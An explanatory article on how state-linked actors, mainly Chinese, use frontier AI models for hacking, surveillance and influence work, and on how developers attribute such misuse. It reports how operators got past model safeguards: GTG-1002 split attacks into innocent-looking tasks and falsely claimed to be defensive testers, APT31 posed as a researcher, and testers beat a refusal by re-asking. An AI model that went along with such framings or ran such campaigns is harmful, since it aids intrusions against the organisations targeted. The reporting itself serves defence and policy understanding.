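# State-linked use of frontier AI models in the competition between China and the United States

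## Why governments want frontier models, and how anyone gets access to them

State-linked use of frontier AI models means use of the most capable commercial AI systems by governments, or by people who work for a government or serve its aims with its knowledge. In the competition between China and the United States, it covers hacking, surveillance, propaganda, weapons research and military planning. American companies make the strongest models. They prohibit customers in China from much of this use, and they sell the US government access for some of it under contract.

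A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. The same general-purpose model can draft a letter, translate an intercepted message and look for a mistake in a program, so a developer that wants to sell the first ability also ends up with the other two. A model usually loses its frontier status within months.

Most people know these models as chatbots, which answer a question and leave the person to decide what to do next. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps with tools. Software gives the model a goal and a way to act, such as a command line. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to decide on its next command. This cycle can continue for hours.

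The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has a simulated company network for agents to attack. It contains about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with a foothold in the network and works alone from there. In July 2026, the American models that were best at hacking completed 28.5 steps on average, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not carry over to a well-guarded target. It does explain why governments are interested, since they are short of people who can do this work.

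### What the two governments want

Most lists of reasons governments want frontier models begin with finding software flaws. An unrepaired flaw gives attackers a way into every machine that runs the program, so defenders need to find it too. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports on a September 2026 article by Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, in the journal of the country's internet regulator. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

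Chen's first worry, though, was the political risk that "hostile forces" could use AI to produce rumours cheaply and in bulk. He also criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and called AI an "international public good". The article can be read as a statement of aims: to protect China's infrastructure, maintain the Party's hold on public opinion, and widen access to the technology. Chen did not discuss China's offensive hacking, which Beijing routinely denies.

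The stated American goal is to stay ahead in AI. When the Commerce Department published an early test of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised "continued U.S. leadership in AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His remarks appeared in a release from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

Neither official said much about particular operations. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, was more specific before a Senate committee in April 2026. He thinks China's military values AI for targeting (combining data from many sensors to locate something) and for judging an adversary's intentions (The Washington Times, 2026). This is an American officer's view of a rival, but he added that the Chinese are "right to see that", so it is also fair evidence of what American commanders want.

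Intelligence agencies collect far more text, audio and imagery than their analysts can get through, and a model can translate and sort it. Weapons programmes need a lot of code for tasks such as running simulations and processing sensor data. Censorship and propaganda are language work, since they involve deciding which posts to remove and writing posts that sound like many different people. In the report that The Washington Times summarises, Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists censorship, surveillance, influence campaigns and espionage among China's uses of AI. He also raises biological weapons as a concern.

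In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan describes China's national AI programmes as mainly an effort to put AI into manufacturing, health care, research and government services. He adds that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and attack.

### The agencies and the companies

Three kinds of Chinese agency appear repeatedly in the cases. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Communist Party and has its own hacking units. The Ministry of State Security runs civilian intelligence and the secret police. The public security bureaus are the provincial and city police, whose duties include monitoring online dissent. All of them buy services from private contractors, and a contractor's employee may well use an ordinary commercial account.

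On the American side, "the Pentagon" is shorthand for the Defense Department. The department's National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Cyber Command carries out military operations in computer networks and shares a headquarters with the NSA in Maryland. All three can get American models openly, through contracts with the developers.

Few companies make those models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini), with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China has dozens of developers. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. Alibaba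 (Qwen), ByteDance (Doubao), Tencent and Baidu are large technology companies with their own model families. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released a model that briefly ranked among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Gul points out that having so many developers leaves China with no single point of failure. It also limits what the United States can achieve by acting against any one Chinese lab.

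### Three routes to a model

The most direct way to get access to a frontier model is through the developer's own service, either a chat application or an interface that lets a customer's software send requests. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay on computers the developer controls, and every request passes through those computers. The developer can therefore see the text going in and out, along with the account, payment details and network address, although contracts with some business customers limit what it may keep. It can run classifiers, smaller programs that flag dangerous requests, and it can block a reply, close an account or withdraw the model. It cannot see who is actually using the account or what happens to the output afterwards.

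Customers can also buy access through large cloud companies that host other developers' closed models. The weights stay private, and the model still refuses the requests it was trained to refuse. But the cloud company knows who the customer is and the developer may not, and how much of the traffic the developer sees depends on the contract between the two firms. The developer may have to ask the cloud company to cut a customer off.

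Proxy resellers, a less transparent kind of intermediary, pass their customers' requests to a model through accounts registered to other people. The developer can see the requests, but they appear under the account holder's name, often seem to come from a country other than the customer's, and are mixed with many other customers' work. If the developer closes the account, the reseller can open another.

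The third route is to download the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's service, so the developer cannot see how it is used. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers, bans and withdrawal all require control over access, which the developer permanently loses by publishing the weights. A developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training, and sometimes they don't need to. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusal by asking again.

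Running a large downloaded model requires expensive hardware. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires a server with several data-centre chips. A lone hacker would probably rent time from a hosting company, which could then monitor the work and refuse service. A ministry can buy the server and run a model that sends no usage data to anyone and that no foreign company can alter or switch off. For secret work, that privacy and control may matter more than access to a somewhat better model.

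*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, notes that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights. A Chinese agency can therefore use good models even if American companies refuse to serve it. It needs an American service only for what Chinese models cannot yet do, so the value of denying it access depends heavily on how far ahead the American models are.

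### How large was the American lead in 2026?

Published estimates of the US lead over China ranged from zero to about nine months. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, put it at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The research group Epoch AI, using data through December 2025, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, estimated the lead at two to three months in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily.

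Much of the spread comes from the choice of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which testers score models. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used a method from school examinations that gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability equals difficulty. Fitting this to all the results gives one ability score per model, and the lag is the time since an American model first reached the same score. For V4 Pro, that model was GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked level with American models only two months old.

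A comparison with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 shows where the difference arises. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 60%. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the public tests, or the model may be weaker at long practical tasks; these results do not show which. CAISI belongs to a department whose head had already declared that "American AI dominates", so its findings call for some care. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score. Its estimate of eight months is therefore more credible than DeepSeek's estimate of two, at least for the abilities it measured.

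Estimates in percentages are harder to interpret. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March, based on scores of 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one (The Next Web, 2026). The scores come from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote. On the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap means that voters prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. This small difference in preference can't be converted into months, and it is weak evidence about hacking or weapons work. Bloomberg Intelligence, using a different measure, put the gap at about 9% in May and 3% after a DeepSeek release in September, according to China Daily.

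The release of Kimi K3 in July showed the problem. Axios, in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), said America's commanding lead was gone because K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in an Arena test of web-page coding. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) noted that K3 ranked third in the world for overall intelligence that month. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published their hacking results. K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a test using 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

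Both accounts can be right because they measure different abilities, but the second matters more to a state that wants to break into networks. Even there the lead is limited, since K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate analysis, also from the second half of July, AISI put Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested before K3, four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

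Computing power is the second reason for disagreement, and it matters more to the gap's future than to its present size. A lab with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer users, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains, though it can recover some of the loss through efficiency. People who expect the lead to last stress the chips, while those who expect it to vanish point to how much Chinese labs have done with fewer. Some evidence for the first view came in November 2026, when anonymous sources told The Business Times, for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), that Z.ai's next flagship was late, partly because American developers had got better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. They also said Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months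 to a year or more if new US rules cut off its overseas computing.

Finally, all of these tests compare only models that testers could access. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible" that China had very good private models, and that Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise. He offered no evidence of such a model. American developers also hold models back. In June, the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If unreleased models are included, the gap between the two countries' best systems could be wider or narrower than any of the published figures.

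## Who counts as state-linked, and how developers decide

When a developer finds someone in China using its model to track dissidents or break into networks, the user could be a police officer, a contractor's employee or a student. The developer can close the account without finding out which. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so anyone who uses it there is already breaking the company's rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes a case, numbered GTG-17001, in which the company banned a China-based account for weapons work that it could not attribute to any specific entity. (GTG numbers are Anthropic's labels for groups it has found misusing its models.)

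To accuse a government, rather than just ban an account, a developer must judge who is behind the activity. To make this judgement, called attribution, it has to know what sort of link to a state it is looking for.

### Five grades of link

A state organ is a government body whose own staff use the model to do their jobs. For example, Anthropic believes that a city's cyber police unit and a local state security bureau were responsible for parts of GTG-14021, a surveillance case. A police officer who uses Claude to run a private business would not belong in this grade, because nobody in government asked for the work.

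A contractor is a firm or freelancer that a government pays for particular work but does not employ. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a hacking group the FBI calls QTFY, which worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the PLA. The grade depends on the job as well as the firm. A company that sells software to the police may also steal data for its own profit, and it is acting for the state only in the first case.

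Defence researchers are harder to classify. A military academy employee belongs to the government, while a university engineer with a defence grant is closer to a contractor. Unlike police or intelligence units, both choose many of their own problems, and their prototypes may never reach users. Anthropic assessed the person behind GTG-17002, who built targeting software, as a defence researcher linked to institutions that included the PLA Academy of Military Sciences. That establishes a state connection, but it doesn't show that a commander ordered the software. Research at a state institution isn't necessarily military, either. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

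A company acts with government awareness when officials know it is doing something that serves the state's aims and let it continue, even if they did not order it or pay for it. Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of covertly training their models on the outputs of American ones, "likely with Chinese government awareness". An intelligence agency might have evidence of what officials in Beijing knew, but a developer looking at its own traffic almost certainly would not.

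Finally, there are private people whose aims match the state's, such as a nationalist who hacks foreign ministries as a hobby. If no government employs them, pays them or knows what they are doing, they are not state-linked, even if their work is useful to one. The grade can depend on who funds the work, as in GTG-27005, a Russian case. Anthropic judged that the developers of drone-swarm software were a small freelance team and not a state entity. The team claimed to have money from Russia's Ministry of Defence. Anthropic could not verify this, but if it is true, they were contractors.

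Published accounts often blur these grades. "China-based" describes only a location. "State-aligned" usually means that the targets or messages suit a government, and "nexus" means some unspecified connection. "State-sponsored" is the strongest term, since it implies that the state pays for or directs the work. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) reports that Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind GTG-1002, a hacking campaign of September 2025. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking groups and techniques, makes a weaker claim, listing the same group as a "likely China nexus espionage actor".

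### What a developer can see

A clue helps with attribution only if it is more common under one explanation than under the others. Prompts in Chinese make a Russian operator unlikely, but they don't help distinguish a Chinese police officer from a Chinese student. Activity that stops at night in Beijing and during Chinese holidays suggests where someone lives, and perhaps that the work is a job. But a ministry and its contractors keep much the same hours, and Taiwan and Singapore share Beijing's time zone. The volume and regularity of the work can be slightly more informative. In GTG-14022, the operator processed between 15 and more than 30 news articles a day, which Anthropic took as a sign of a bureaucracy.

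Developers can't rely on account data to identify users in China, who have to disguise it to get an account. They connect through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide their location, or buy access from resellers. Some use stolen keys (credentials that let software send requests to a model), so their activity appears under the rightful owner's name.

Shared infrastructure can connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated. Two of the three operations in GTG-14021 used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, but this is fairly weak evidence because such a VPN has many customers. Anthropic gives an example of a misleading link, in which some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used were also passing along requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi because the competing companies were buying from the same resellers.

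The most informative evidence is usually what people paste into the model. An operator in GTG-14021 used Claude to write an internal manual on using AI in a state security bureau. In GTG-14020, which involved files on religious figures, one user disclosed that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. Anthropic also found reports that followed government templates and used the Party's own terms.

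People lie to chatbots and also give them roles to play. The operator in GTG-17001 claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector, but Anthropic thinks the operator was connected to a Chinese one. In GTG-14022, the operator told Claude to act as a senior analyst serving the Chinese government. Users often assign a model a role to get the style of answer they want, so an instruction like this is weak evidence of who employs them.

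The choice of targets is evidence of a state link when acting on them would require state powers. Harassment of Uyghur activists abroad is weak evidence by itself, because many private nationalists would be glad to do it. But the operator in GTG-14010 singled out people with relatives still living in Xinjiang, and Anthropic points out that only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage. Some documents in GTG-14022 recommended enforcement measures that only a government could take. Such details make a purely private operation less likely, but they do not show whether the user was an official or a contractor writing for one.

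For decades, investigators used the sophistication of a hacking campaign to tell states from amateurs, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Anthropic now considers sophistication unreliable because it has seen a lone activist, several criminals and a Russian espionage operator run campaigns that would until recently have needed teams of specialists.

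Developers lack direct evidence of employment or tasking, such as a payroll record, a contract or an order from a superior. They also see only the work done on their own models. OpenAI found a group of Chinese-language accounts using ChatGPT to plan phishing software that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations at OpenAI, said that people who use several models leave investigators with "just a glimpse" of how they use any one of them, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*. Investigators on the victim's side can examine the attack but may not be able to identify the model. The Israeli security firm Dream examined an intrusion by AI agents into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026 and could not determine which model the attackers had used, Lee notes.

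Developers can fill some of these gaps by sharing information. Axios reported that OpenAI had confirmed that a group it had already banned was the same one Anthropic had flagged. This is evidence that the two companies had found the same actor, but it does not show whom that actor worked for.

### Low, medium and high confidence

Anthropic attaches confidence levels to some of its judgements but does not define the terms, which come from intelligence work. In American intelligence agencies' published estimates, high confidence means that a judgement rests on good information, often from several sources. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not well enough corroborated. Low confidence means that it is fragmentary or comes from doubtful sources. These levels describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability that the judgement is correct, so "low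 confidence" does not mean, say, a 20% chance. Anthropic may use the terms in roughly this way, although it does not say so.

The table lists Anthropic's judgements in the main Chinese cases, including the level it gave for GTG-1002 in 2025.

| Case | Who Anthropic thinks was behind it | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | A state-sponsored group | High |
| GTG-14022 | A contractor with government clients | Medium |
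| GTG-14010 | A contractor for state security | Low |
| GTG-14021 | A city cyber police unit, someone at a police academy, and a local state security bureau | None given |
| GTG-17002 | A defence researcher | None given |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | None given |
| Distillation campaigns | Named Chinese AI companies | High |

A developer's confidence level applies to a specific claim, which may not be whether a state was involved. In the distillation cases, Anthropic is highly confident that particular companies were responsible, but this implies nothing about government involvement. For GTG-14010, which tried to recruit informants in Syria, Anthropic judges with low confidence that the operator was a contractor working for state security "rather than a state security organ acting directly". Elsewhere in the same case study, it calls the operation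 "PRC government-aligned" without qualification. The doubt therefore seems to be mostly about the kind of state link, and much less about whether there was one.

It is less clear why GTG-14010 got a lower rating than GTG-14022. The operator in GTG-14010 drafted bids and brochures for surveillance systems aimed at government clients, which is about as direct a sign of a contractor as a developer is likely to see. The published account includes no comparable evidence for GTG-14022, a media-monitoring operation. GTG-14010 may have been rated lower because its evidence was mixed, since selling surveillance systems is a vendor's work but recruiting informants abroad is normally an intelligence officer's. Anthropic may also have had evidence that it did not publish. Either way, an outsider can't reconstruct the ratings from the report.

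GTG-14021 poses a different problem because it groups three operations with different kinds of user under one number. Anthropic describes one of the users as a police academy student in one passage and as a "police academic" in another. A student practising on real names and an official preparing real summonses would be linked to the state to different degrees, even if they asked Claude for identical text.

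### Two undergraduates in Changsha

GTG-10007 is the hardest Chinese case to classify. Anthropic calls it a "sustained espionage operation" by Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. The company identified two of them as undergraduates studying computing at a university in the province. One had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. The group looked for flaws in security products and targeted about fifty organisations.

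Some of this activity resembles state work. The group scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. It also ran an automated system that collected foreign military doctrine and defence news, then summarised both in the style of intelligence reports. Anthropic considers this collection "aligned with state intelligence priorities".

According to Anthropic, the operators' hands-on efforts were exclusively against victims inside China. This suggests that the operators were neither an intelligence service seeking foreign secrets nor students acting without permission. Such a service would have little reason to spend its hackers' time on Chinese companies, and the students would risk a police investigation. Anthropic also reports that the group retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, but does not explain how that fits with its claim about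 domestic victims. The automated part of the operation may have taken the records without an operator's direct involvement, but this is a guess.

At least three explanations are consistent with the published facts. The students may have been working for a contractor with government clients. They may have been building a portfolio for job interviews and scouted foreign ministries to impress an employer. Or they may have wanted to sell the flaws and the data to any buyer. An internship and a job interview show that one of them was close to the industry from which the Chinese state hires contractors, but they don't establish that the group had a contract, and there is no published evidence that any official knew what the group was doing.

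On that evidence, GTG-10007 belongs with private people whose aims partly match the state's. Anthropic names no government employer and has not shown enough to justify the word "espionage". CyberScoop treated the case as an example of small actors gaining abilities that only states used to have, which seems the safer interpretation. But it also said two undergraduates ran the whole operation, whereas Anthropic says only that two of the operators were undergraduates. Learning who the others were could change how the group is classified.

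### Objections to the developers' reports

Developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so readers can't use them to estimate how common state-linked misuse is or which country does the most. The selection is also skewed in a way Anthropic doesn't control, because the easiest operators to attribute are those who paste official templates into Claude or mention where they work. Careful operators may never appear in a report, or may appear without being linked to a state.

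Outsiders can seldom check a developer's attribution. The Star noted that Anthropic had not disclosed how it identified the hackers in the GTG-1002 case or named the roughly 30 organisations they targeted. Anthropic's 2026 report gives more detail, and several cases from other countries have some outside support. For example, a group that tracks Russian influence independently confirmed who was behind an operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic cites no comparable confirmation of who was behind the Chinese surveillance cases. The company has reasonable grounds for withholding some of the evidence, since publishing a detection method would help people evade it. But readers then have to trust the company about who was responsible, which is the point most open to dispute.

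Independent evidence occasionally turns up. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*, an article on a security news site, describes how researchers traced a group of servers in Hong Kong and found a directory that someone had left open on one of them. Its 2,431 files included victims' source code, attack scripts and logs with notes in Simplified Chinese, and showed that Claude Code and a DeepSeek model were used in the intrusions. Anyone who copied the files could check this without relying on a developer. The notes don't identify an employer, but Deepwatch, a security company, filed what appears to be the same campaign under "Chinese State-Sponsored".

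Leaks from contractors can provide missing evidence of who the client was, but outsiders often see only part of the data. When someone posted internal data from the Chinese security company Knownsec in November 2025, few people downloaded it before it disappeared. DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* (2026) is based on only 65 documents from a much larger set.

The companies also have something to gain from these accusations. Anthropic published its report on 10 September 2026. Two days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for continued restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Such restrictions would hold back Anthropic's competitors, several of which it accuses of distillation in the report. This interest is a stronger reason to doubt the distillation accusations than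 the surveillance cases. Anthropic admits that in one surveillance case Claude complied across many sessions without any safeguard intervening, which a company inventing evidence to flatter itself would probably have left out. OpenAI's findings were also modest, mostly showing hackers improving methods they already had, as Axios reported. Developers may still be biased towards calling an ambiguous user "state-aligned", since doing so carries little risk for them and makes a case more newsworthy.

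American companies also report on foreign governments far more than on their own. Anthropic's cases involve state bodies or officials from China, Russia, Iran, Mali and the United Arab Emirates, and none concerns the US government. This is partly because American agencies use the models under contract, and companies don't count what the contract allows as misuse, even if a Chinese user would lose an account for something similar. A list of misuse cases therefore can't show which government uses the models more, or more harmfully. Chinese developers don't correct the imbalance because, as Lee points out, they publish no reports on criminal use of their models.

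### China's denials and the developers' replies

Chinese officials usually respond to accusations in general terms. When asked in September 2025 about a hacking advisory issued by the United States and its allies, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China "always opposes and fights hacking activities", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025). Two months later, his colleague Lin Jian said he was not familiar with Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 but objected to "accusations made without evidence", The Star reported. After the September 2026 advisory on distillation, Mao Ning urged the United States to stop making unfounded accusations and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026).

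A government would issue denials like these whether or not it had ordered the activity, so they are weak evidence in any particular case. Lin's complaint about evidence is stronger, given how little Anthropic had published about its attribution. China's Commerce Ministry responded more specifically to the American claims about distillation. It called them groundless but added that many AI companies use the technique, and it accused Washington of pursuing a monopoly, ABC News reported. That argument is partly about whether the practice is wrong, rather than whether it happened.

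Beijing also accuses the United States of cyberattacks. In March 2025, when a reporter asked about the US indictment of 12 Chinese nationals for hacking, Lin pointed to two attacks on Chinese technology companies that a Chinese agency had blamed on American intelligence, according to Xinhua's *China rejects US groundless accusations on cyberattack* (2025). That October, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of using 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons" against China's national time centre, Fortune (2025) reported. The ministry said the operation began with flaws in a foreign brand of mobile phone, which it did not name. Outsiders therefore have much the same difficulty checking this claim as they do with Anthropic's.

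The developers' main reply to their critics is that they have a duty to disclose. Anthropic says it publishes cases so that other developers can recognise similar activity and governments can see threats forming. It was more curt with Beijing after Chinese authorities warned in July 2026 of security risks in older versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which is popular with Chinese developers. Anthropic responded that users in China had never had permission to use it, according to Chow (2026), in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks*. That accurately describes the company's rules but does not establish whether the older versions were safe.

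## State-linked hacking: from asking questions to running operations

Hacking has the longest public record of any state-linked use of frontier models. In early 2024, the known cases involved hackers who asked a chatbot to explain, translate or debug something. By December 2026, American officials suspected China-linked hackers of using AI agents to break into an FBI database and a system the CIA uses. Over that period, models began to give hackers more help and to do more of the work without a person. Either change can happen without the other, and neither measures how much damage an attack did.

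### Uplift and autonomy

Uplift is what an actor can do with a model beyond what it could do with the next best tool. Anthropic looks at it in terms of speed, scale and depth, which are roughly how quickly attackers go from choosing a target to stealing its data, how many targets they can handle at once, and how far beyond their own skills they can work with a model's help.

Anthropic compares an attack with AI to the same attack without it. If a hacker needs 40 hours to find a flaw alone, two hours with a free Chinese model and one hour with Claude, then Claude saves 39 hours by Anthropic's measure but only one compared with the Chinese model. The 39-hour figure is the right one for judging whether AI makes hacking easier, but closing the hacker's Claude account would add only one hour of work, because the hacker could switch to the Chinese model.

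Autonomy is how much of an operation a model carries out without a person making the decisions. At the low end, a hacker reads the model's answer and decides what to do with it. Further along, an agent runs commands inside a victim's network while a person picks each target. At the high end, agents scan, break in and copy data for hours or days with very little supervision.

Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as "separate axes", and explains the difference in terms of an attacker's costs and returns. An attack is worth making when its value if it succeeds, multiplied by the chance of success, is greater than its cost. For example, an attack with a 5% chance of stealing data worth $20,000 is worth making if it costs less than $1,000. That wouldn't pay for a week of a skilled person's work, but it would probably pay for an afternoon of an agent's. Autonomy therefore makes smaller and better-defended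 targets worth attacking, but it does little to change the value of a successful attack. The harm depends on whose system it is and what the attacker can do once inside.

Two cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report show that a more autonomous operation is not necessarily more harmful. GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, had 13 agents collecting documents on a schedule without human involvement, but much of what they collected was already public. In GTG-20006, a Russian espionage case, a person made each targeting decision, and the group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

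### Research, translation and debugging

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five state-affiliated hacking groups, two of them Chinese. The Chinese groups had used OpenAI's models to research companies and security tools, translate technical papers, debug code and draft text that was probably meant for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files). OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave hackers only limited help beyond what public non-AI tools already offered. The models also had almost no autonomy, since a person had to read each answer and act on it.

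Google's findings for 2025 were similar. In January of that year, it reported that Gemini was making malicious users more productive but not giving them new capabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that government-backed hackers consistently used Gemini throughout 2025 to write code, gather information about targets, read up on publicly known flaws and get help after a break-in.

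Four China-based groups appear in that edition. A group that was probably APT41 pasted documentation for open-source tools into Gemini and asked it to explain the tools. (APT, for "advanced persistent threat", is a label security companies give to groups they usually consider state-backed.) UNC795 used Gemini several days a week to fix its code, and Gemini refused its requests to build things that Google prohibits. Temp.HEX used Gemini to compile profiles of individuals, including people in Pakistan, and soon afterwards included similar targets in Pakistan in a hacking campaign. Google saw no direct link between the research and the targeting, but even a developer that can read the prompts may not be able to tell whether they made a difference.

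APT31 went a little further. It told Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out Hexstrike, a tool that lets a model operate other hacking tools, and had Gemini analyse possible attacks on specific targets in the United States. Google Threat Intelligence Group still concluded that no state-backed group had achieved "breakthrough capabilities". Google sells both Gemini and protection against hackers, so it has commercial reasons both to play down the threat and to play it up. It also has the most information about people who use Gemini, and might miss a group that had moved on to running agents with another company's model.

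Three months later, the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a suspected China-linked actor using agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The actor deployed Hexstrike, which kept a running record of each target's exposed systems, and the agent chose the next scanning tool on its own. A second tool looked for flaws and checked whether they were real. This is good evidence of autonomy but weak evidence of harm, because Google does not report that either target was breached.

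By the end of November, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian government networks, had issued a warning that named Hexstrike as one of five AI attack frameworks, according to ThreatRoundup's *CISA: AI Attack Frameworks Are Hitting Agencies, Same Old Holes* (2026). CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used such frameworks against federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. APT31 had been trying out Hexstrike about a year before the warning.

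Google's May report also describes the first case in which the company believes an attacker used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. The exploit bypassed a second login check but required a valid password first. Google Threat Intelligence Group had high confidence that the attackers had used a model, partly because their code had a tidy, textbook style and included an invented severity score. The model was probably not Gemini. Chinese and North Korean groups had shown strong interest in using AI to find flaws, but the attackers in this case were criminals with no known state backing.

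### GTG-1002

Anthropic had described a far more autonomous operation six months before Google's May report. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operation targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

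The operators built a system around Claude Code and connected it to ordinary hacking tools, most of them open source, through a standard interface that lets models use other software. The system broke each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a server or checking a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. It also tracked progress and decided when to start the next stage.

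The operators got past Claude's training partly by splitting the work into tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. They also falsely claimed to work for real cybersecurity companies and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests, which require many of the same steps as an attack. The deception worked long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

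Anthropic divides the operation into six phases, which the table summarises.

| Phase | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets and set up the false story |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once | Almost nothing |
| Finding and using flaws | Looked for flaws, then wrote and tested attack code | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
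| Spreading through the network | Collected login credentials and tested where they worked | Reviewed the credentials and approved access to sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Record-keeping | Documented the whole attack so that it could resume later | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

Human operators spent very little time on each approval. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in through it, while an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second, faster than a person could type instructions.

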